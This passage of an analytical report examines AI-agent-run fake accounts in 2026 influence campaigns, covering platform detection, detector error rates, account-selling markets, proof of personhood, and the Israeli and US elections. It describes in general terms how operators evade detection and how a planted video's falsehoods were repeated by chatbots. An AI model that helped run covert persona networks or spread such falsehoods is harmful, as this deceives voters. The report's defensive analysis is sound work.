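The evidence also has little to do with agents. Every network in the report used generative AI, but Meta describes automated accounts in only a few. The report therefore shows that better pictures and text don't prevent detection, but not how well detection would work against hundreds of capable agents. Meta expects agents to put new pressure on its defenses, and describes the defenders' advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite".

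Crichton's claim has a different weakness, since it is about the technology in general rather than these accounts, and mainly about how an account looks. An agent could convince everyone who reads its comments and still share a device with hundreds of other accounts. Crichton and Meta can therefore both be right, at least about large networks. Comparing accounts helps less with small ones.

An outside test was less favorable to one of Meta's sites. NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research center for the alliance, measured how many inauthentic comments reached advertisements on five platforms.

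| Platform | Result |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 340% of the expected number of comments after 72 hours |
| X | About 25% |
| YouTube | About 21% |
| Facebook | Stronger resistance |
| TikTok | 0% |

This test avoids the bias in Meta's evidence, because the researchers knew about the fake comments from the start. Instagram did worst, and most of the accounts in both the Iranian meme network and the Israeli network were on Instagram. But Facebook, which Meta also owns, did much better, so the result may depend more on how a site treats comments on ads than on what Meta can detect. The test also doesn't show that agents wrote the comments or that Instagram would have left them up for long.

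Detecting a campaign early matters as much as detecting it at all. Meta usually blocks the ads of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. It caught the Iranian "creators" and "amplifiers" before they had built an audience, but caught the meme network only after it had gained its followers. Meta counts all three as successes in its reports.

A company could settle much of the argument by letting independent auditors run a known number of harmless agent accounts on its site, then publishing how many its systems detected and how quickly. IntelEye's experiment was close to this kind of test, but nobody has published why most of IntelEye's accounts failed.

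### What detection studies can and can't show

Researchers usually train a detector on accounts already labeled as human or automated, then test it on other labeled accounts. Some now design detectors specifically for accounts run by language models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), for example, combines the meaning of an account's posts with patterns in its behavior. Including behavior makes sense because agents weaken the evidence from text more than other evidence.

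High scores in such tests can be misleading. If the human accounts are a random sample, most will post rarely, and a detector can do well by flagging anyone who posts a lot. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* proposes a harder comparison with "active-benign" users, real people who post as often as bots but don't coordinate. It also recommends training a detector on an old election and testing it on current discussions, or training on X and testing on Mastodon, a smaller social network. Detectors often fail these tests because bot personas keep changing.

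Old data make the problem worse. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) examines whether an account's past can help identify bots in the era of language models. It credits several public collections of accounts, including Cresci-2017 and TwiBot-20. As their names suggest, both are older than ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. A detector could identify every bot in those collections and still miss an agent that reads a conversation before replying.

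If agents are rare, many of the accounts flagged by a detector will belong to real people, even if the detector works on new accounts. Suppose a site has a million accounts, 10,000 of them run by agents, and a detector finds 95% of the agents but wrongly flags 5% of the people. In a test with equal numbers of agents and people, 95% of the accounts it flags would be agents. On the site, it would flag 9,500 agents and 49,500 people, so about 84% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

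Companies can reduce these errors by requiring several independent signals and having people review uncertain cases. But even a small error rate affects many users on a large site. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. For every 100 billion posts and comments, that could mean up to 100 million mistakes. A company that removed accounts more aggressively to catch agents would silence more real people, including some who post constantly about politics.

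### What Meta, TikTok and X did

Meta has published the most about networks that may belong to the campaigns in the Times article. It removed the Iranian and Israeli networks and posted technical indicators from its cases to GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Other companies and researchers can use these indicators to look for the same operators.

Campaigns sometimes return after a platform removes them. Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's sites stopped in late January 2026, but the campaign returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. Meta believes disruption usually displaces threats rather than eliminating them. Agents could make it cheaper to rebuild after a removal, but the operators would still need new accounts.

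TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and prevented the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts, according to *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026). These figures suggest that much of the enforcement happens at sign-up, which an agent would have to get through to open its own accounts. But most spam has nothing to do with politics, and the totals don't show whether any of the accounts belonged to the campaigns the officials described.

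In July, TikTok also announced a test of systems to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). Limiting the test to a few sensitive topics seems reasonable, because mistakes would affect fewer users. However, the test focuses on AI-generated material, so it may miss agents that share ordinary memes.

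NATO StratCom COE found that TikTok was the only platform to respond directly to its experiment and to publish detailed information about covert influence operations during the period it studied. But the Russian trade site SecurityLab complained in October that TikTok's reports count billions of fake likes and contain almost no precise data on what influence operations achieved. These assessments can both be fair, since TikTok can be more open than its competitors and still omit the data that matters most.

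In July, before the Times article, X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, objected to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop". This is the clearest statement by any of the three companies against accounts that act on their own. But X described the accounts as spam, and The News International doesn't mention any government or political campaign behind them.

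In late August, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only about 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and data centers. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* mentions "thousands of followers" in its headline, a small audience for an operation of that size. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had described a probably Chinese campaign on the same subject two months earlier, but nobody has confirmed a link between the two.

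X's figure is far higher than Two Six Technologies' estimate of 5,000 to 11,000 active inauthentic pro-China accounts. Both figures could be right, because Two Six Technologies counted only active accounts that shared certain political content, and most of the bot farm may have been dormant or used for something else.

There is too little evidence to connect the bot farm to the Chinese campaign in the Times article, although X disclosed the bot farm only three weeks before the article. Coverage of the article doesn't give the campaign's topic or size, and X's announcement, as DiResta describes it, was about inauthentic accounts, not agents.

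DiResta calls the announcement X's first public takedown in years. Before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter often gave outside researchers the posts of networks it had removed. In October 2022 it released data on six networks, three Chinese and three Iranian, that had targeted the US midterm elections. DiResta's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. A count of accounts alone could have exaggerated the threat from these networks.

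Such checks have become harder. Researchers on a Lawfare podcast linked the difficulty of detecting accounts partly to cuts in the teams that investigate abuse at social media companies. TikTok and X do not appear to have responded publicly to the September report. If they have logs from the campaigns, they could release the posts to researchers without revealing how they detected the accounts.

### The market in ready-made accounts

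IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, so it did not need agents that could open them. The coverage doesn't identify the sellers, but Meta's fraud cases show how such a market can work. One group mass-produces accounts and lets them age, because older accounts look less suspicious, and another group uses them. Meta considers this division of labor the most likely explanation for the dormant accounts from Pakistan, though the same people may have planned to both create and use them.

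Specialization makes operations harder to eliminate, because a seller can survive the loss of any one customer. It also gives investigators another chance to detect the accounts, because an account's device, location, language or subject may change when it is sold, and many accounts from the same seller may change at once. The Chinese accounts that switched together from Indonesian advertising to the Hong Kong protests are an example.

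Unlike action against an AI model, action against account sellers affects any operation that buys accounts, whether it uses DeepSeek, Claude or human employees. It can also happen before anyone sees a post. Sellers will probably return under new names, but higher prices and more accounts that no longer work would make large networks less attractive to run.

### Proof of personhood and labels

A more ambitious remedy is proof of personhood, a way for users to show that they are real people without having to reveal who they are. An issuer checks that an applicant is a person who has not already received a digital credential, for example by inspecting an identity document or scanning an iris, and then issues one. A social media site can check mathematically that the credential is valid without learning the holder's name. In a strict version, the credential produces the same code each time its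 holder uses it on one site, so the site can refuse a second account. The code is different on every other site, so companies can't use the codes to link a person's accounts.

This would target the running of many accounts at once, which is the main thing that agents make easier. IntelEye would have needed credentials from 10,000 people. The 300 operators in the Chinese official's province, who reportedly shared thousands of accounts with teams elsewhere, would have been limited to one account each per site.

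But a credential proves only that a person obtained it. The holder could let an agent write every post, or sell the credential to someone who would. A small payment might be enough in a poor country, and people who now sell accounts could start selling credentials. The scheme would also do little to stop a small operation like the Iranian meme network, which would have needed at most 31 people to get credentials for its Instagram accounts.

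Requiring credentials would harm people who have done nothing wrong, including those who have no identity documents and those who need a second account to keep their work separate from their religion, sexuality or politics. A credential can hide its holder's name from the social media site, but the issuer may still know who applied, and hackers or governments could obtain its records. A government that controls the issuer could refuse credentials to its critics. Dissidents like those the Chinese operators tried to silence would have good reason not to apply.

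An optional credential would avoid the worst of this. Sites could require it only for activities that are easy to abuse, such as posting hundreds of comments a day, and leave it optional for everything else. But if sites gave verified users much more visibility, anonymous users would still have a smaller audience. Most of the known campaigns reached few people, so a universal requirement would be out of proportion to the harm shown so far.

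Labels for automated accounts require users to give up much less privacy. An account that posts weather warnings or answers customers could declare that software runs it. Covert operators would not label their agents, so the main benefit would be a clear rule that lets a site remove an agent for hiding its automation, without judging its politics or proving that it belonged to a network. The site would still have to detect the automation, which is prone to error, and decide how much AI help makes a person's account an automated one.

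TikTok has joined the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops a standard for labeling pictures and videos with their origin and editing history. Such a label could show that an AI model made a persona's profile photo, but not who controls the account or whether a genuine photograph has a false caption.

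## What governments did, and what was seen in the autumn elections

Unlike social media companies, governments can respond to influence operations by intercepting an operator's messages, bringing charges and warning the whole country. After the Times article appeared, the US government said very little in public about the campaigns. It also went into the November 3 midterm elections without two of the offices it had relied on in 2024.

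### Washington after September 18

In the same week as the article, four agencies briefed members and staff of the congressional intelligence committees on foreign threats to the midterms, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). The agencies were the FBI, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. Administration officials indicated that AI tools had allowed a wider variety of groups to run influence campaigns, including the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia Hezbollah and groups with fewer resources. This fits the article's account of cheaper campaigns, but a small group can join in with just a chatbot that writes fluent English, without an agent to run its accounts.

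The officials planned to issue two more classified reports before the vote but no public warnings. In 2024, the agencies sometimes issued public statements more than once a week. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, got a promise of real-time updates for the committee and pressed for the release of unclassified analysis to voters.

CISA published an election security plan 40 days before the vote. Election officials called it too late, according to ABC News' *election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026). The plan would have been little help against fake accounts. *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) describes guidance on securing systems such as voter registration databases and voting machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* calls attacks on such systems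 election interference, as distinct from influence operations.

The White House's public position had the same emphasis. When Bloomberg asked about foreign disinformation, a spokeswoman listed prosecuting election crimes, strengthening election infrastructure and protecting voters from fraud and coercion, as Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*. In a televised address that summer, President Trump had accused China of acquiring American voter files, but he did not publicly raise election meddling when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

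No member of Congress appears to have published a letter about the Times article. In July, a group of House members had already asked the Justice Department and CISA to study the tactics Russia had used in the Moldovan and Armenian elections (Office of Congresswoman Ross, *Ross Leads Lawmakers in Calling for Federal Review of Russian Election Interference*). By late October, Himes and Senator Mark Warner were reporting better access under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Some members may therefore know much more about the campaigns than they can say publicly.

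### The offices that closed

The Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center. The task force had investigated covert foreign campaigns and shared leads with social media companies. The center had led the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence during the 2024 election, when Jessica Brandt was its director. ODNI issued scheduled public updates before that election, including at 100, 45 and 30 days ahead, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Interference Interrupted* (2024).

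The administration argued that these programs were curtailing free speech. The concern has some substance, because a company that hears from the FBI about a set of posts may feel pressure to delete them, and some may be by Americans. But the argument applies mainly to contacts between officials and social media companies. Telling a county election office or the public about an Iranian campaign doesn't remove anyone's posts. The government could have restricted its contacts with the companies and kept informing election offices and the public.

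A better argument against frequent public warnings is that they can spread the distrust an operator wants. The Council on Foreign Relations describes "perception hacking", in which a foreign government promotes claims of imaginary interference to make people doubt an election. A warning about a network that hardly anyone had noticed could have the same effect. Himes takes the opposite view, that people who know about a threat are better prepared for false claims. Officials could reduce the risk by including in their warnings how far a campaign had spread.

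The critics object mainly to the timing. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Bloomberg. In January 2026, Warner and Himes accused Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, of trying to dismantle the parts of the intelligence community that "identify, assess, and counter foreign threats to U.S. elections" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard’s Presence in Fulton County*, 2026).

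Evidence from the autumn supports part of the critics' case. *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes states and companies reporting less federal help. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and concluded that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. Its report, summarized in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), also found that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts. It is harder to say what voters lost, because the critics don't measure how well the 2024 warnings worked.

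### Israel's election

Israelis voted on October 27, less than six weeks after the Times article. That summer the state comptroller, who audits the government, had called the country's preparations against foreign online influence "fundamentally deficient", according to *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns* reports that Israel had no national policy on the subject and no authority responsible for it. The domestic security service, Shin Bet, reportedly now ranks foreign interference as a top-level threat and has sent staff abroad to study other countries' methods. A defense designed for foreign enemies might still have missed IntelEye's agents.

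The network promoting Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party of National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir, also appeared to be domestic. The watchdog FakeReporter identified more than 100 profiles that used AI-generated pictures and posed as ordinary Israelis. Much of their activity targeted the party's allies, Ettinger reports. When Bezalel Smotrich, who leads a rival right-wing party, campaigned for more Jewish settlement in the Negev and Galilee, the accounts replied that voters "aren't buying this bluff". They also compared the staff of Channel 14, a broadcaster that usually supports Netanyahu, to mercenaries.

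FakeReporter linked the accounts to the office of Ofer Rosenbaum, Otzma Yehudit's campaign manager. It also found that they were all connected to several genuine accounts with direct ties to the campaign. The link to Rosenbaum's office is the important part of the finding. The connections to genuine accounts are weak evidence on their own, because anyone can create profiles that support a politician. The choice of targets is more suggestive, since Otzma Yehudit had an obvious interest in taking votes from other right-wing parties, but a foreign operator who wanted to split the right would have picked the same targets.

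The evidence that AI ran these accounts is weaker than the evidence that they were fake. The comments under each post repeated one or two messages in many variations, which the researchers considered reasonable grounds for suspecting that AI operated the profiles. A language model can easily produce such variations, but so can volunteers with a list of talking points.

According to Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026), the Israeli broadcaster Kan reported that an American company had examined about 55,000 profiles in Israeli political discussions and identified tens of thousands as bots. The company linked a significant part of the influence activity it studied to Iran and attributed some to Qatar and Turkey. Some accounts had been active around the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, went quiet, and returned before the election, in some cases with a new Israeli name, photographs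 and political views. Much of their activity was replying to real Israelis. Some attacked Netanyahu and others praised his rivals, but the company found bots in discussions of parties across the political spectrum.

"Tens of thousands" must mean at least 20,000, or 36% of the 55,000 profiles. Ordinary detector errors are unlikely to explain a share that large, since wrongly flagging 5% of real people would produce at most 2,750 false alarms. Either Israeli political discussion really was full of bots, or the company started with profiles that already looked suspicious, or it used a loose definition of a bot. If the company started with suspicious profiles, the figure would be a poor guide to Israeli political discussion as a whole. Israel National News doesn't name the company or explain how it chose the profiles, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

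The Iranian networks that Meta described in 2026 are also much smaller, with a few dozen to several hundred accounts each. Kan may have covered sites that Meta doesn't own, or combined many separate networks. It may even have counted some of IntelEye's accounts, which also argued about Netanyahu under false identities.

The Otzma Yehudit case also calls for caution because, as Kan's investigation stressed, bots in discussions supporting a politician don't show that the politician or the party operates them. They also don't show that agents were involved, since Israel National News defines bots as accounts run by software that can spread messages and respond to others, which includes simple scripts. The company dated a network of about 40,000 bots to October 2023, well before the agents in the Times article.

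Israeli media reported material from nearly one in five identified disinformation campaigns as genuine news, according to the Jerusalem Post. This is the best indication that foreign campaigns affected Israeli public debate. That coverage would put those campaigns at Category Four or higher on the Breakout Scale. The share for all campaigns is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to notice a campaign that reaches the news.

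A persona can also succeed without journalists. "Rebecca Elia" was an invented 34-year-old from Tel Aviv who belonged to a foreign network. Feuer discovered that they had 45 mutual Facebook friends, including reporters and academics. Her anti-government posts received hundreds of likes and shares. A person could have managed the account, and neither example is known to have involved AI agents.

### The American midterms

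Adelson wrote in September that officials in Washington most feared that agents would be used to influence American voters before the midterms. A month later, Drozdiak's sources described active campaigns by Russia, China and Iran, and considered Russia the most aggressive. Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, while China concentrated on particular races that mattered for US-China policy and Iran tried to undermine faith in the electoral system. Officials and researchers also worried that foreign operators would use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, but it wasn't clear that any were doing so. Schafer was concerned that it had become easy to have agents run a campaign from reconnaissance to distribution, but did not report that this had happened in the election.

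The Russian activity that researchers described was mostly familiar. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports invented claims about Democratic candidates, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and fake posts that imitated real news outlets.

One Russia-linked video spread in a newer way, through AI tools. It appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, and falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has no suspicious account to inspect, and may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. An operator who can get false claims into chatbots' answers therefore has less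 need for thousands of fake accounts posing as voters. In a July study that Drozdiak cites, chatbots presented a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

On October 30, the research company Graphika reported that China's long-running Spamouflage operation was using accounts on X that posed as Americans and questioned the integrity of the election. Their methods closely resembled those of 2024, according to *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026). Four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity were promoting personas styled as Trump supporters. Another, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but now posted pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it, so its follower count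 is weak evidence of the operation's own appeal.

The Chinese embassy denied any interference. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked the operation, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" and called it famously bad at imitating Americans. He thought it had been more effective at harassing and silencing members of the Chinese diaspora.

Together, the two elections produced only one acknowledged case of agents running fake accounts.

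| Activity | Election | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| IntelEye's accounts | Israel | Agents controlled the accounts, according to the company |
| Network promoting Otzma Yehudit | Israel | Profile pictures; researchers suspected that AI also operated the accounts |
| Foreign networks reported by Kan | Israel | Software operated the accounts, but its type is unclear |
| Russian fakes | United States | Manipulated videos |
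| Talarico video | United States | AI probably generated the video, and chatbots repeated its claims |
| Spamouflage accounts | United States | None reported |

The acknowledged case came from a private Israeli company in its own country's election, which is not what the American officials feared.

On Election Day, an election security center reported limited threats, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A bomb threat briefly forced voters at one Ohio polling place to vote outdoors. Equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Real glitches like these are useful to a covert campaign because its accounts can repeat what some Americans already believe, and are harder to find among everyone else making the same claims.

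### Why a quiet election proves little

The lack of a reported campaign is good evidence that none took place only if someone would probably have reported one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the midterms there was a 50% chance that a foreign state would run a campaign with agents. If investigators would find and publicize such a campaign 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 17%. If they would do so 20% of the time, it should fall only to about 44%. The autumn of 2026 was probably closer to the second case, because the government had decided against public warnings, two of its specialist offices no longer existed, and AI companies could not monitor models that operators had downloaded.

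Technology companies and independent monitors filled part of the gap with threat reports. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) says such reports offer "a glimpse" of how foreign tactics are changing. But the companies and monitors usually can't tell AI agents from people, so some of the activity that researchers called familiar could have involved agents using old tactics.

Official reviews are slow to appear. The intelligence agencies finished their classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but had not released a public version by late September 2026. Matishak's sources said it found no evidence that any adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. That doesn't mean nobody was persuaded. American investigations concentrate on how common such campaigns are and how they work, because too many things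 affect a vote to isolate the effect of one operation.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence against a large, successful campaign than against a small one. If agents had pushed an invented story into national news or a candidate's speeches, journalists would have had something to trace, as they did with the Talarico video. A few hundred accounts commenting under popular posts could easily have gone unnoticed, and would probably have had little effect.

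### What a proper count would need

To count agent-run campaigns, investigators would first have to define them. An account whose operator approves a batch of comments every morning might count under one definition but not another. Investigators would then need a random sample of accounts that discuss the election, including ones nobody had reported, along with the companies' data on devices, sign-ups and timing. To tell agents from people or simple scripts, they would also need confirmed examples, for instance from an operator's seized computers or IntelEye's records.

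They would also have to estimate how many accounts they had missed, and a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake would help. Suppose a social media company finds 200 agent-run accounts and an outside team, working separately, finds 150, with 50 accounts on both lists. The outside team found a quarter of the company's 200. If it also found a quarter of all such accounts, there were about 600. The two teams together found 300 different accounts, so they missed about half. The real number would probably be higher, because an account that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other to find too.

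A count of accounts would still not measure reach. The companies would also have to report how many real people saw the posts and how many of those people could vote in the election. Investigators would need to apply the same method to an earlier election to tell whether agents had made covert campaigns more common or better detection had only made them easier to find.
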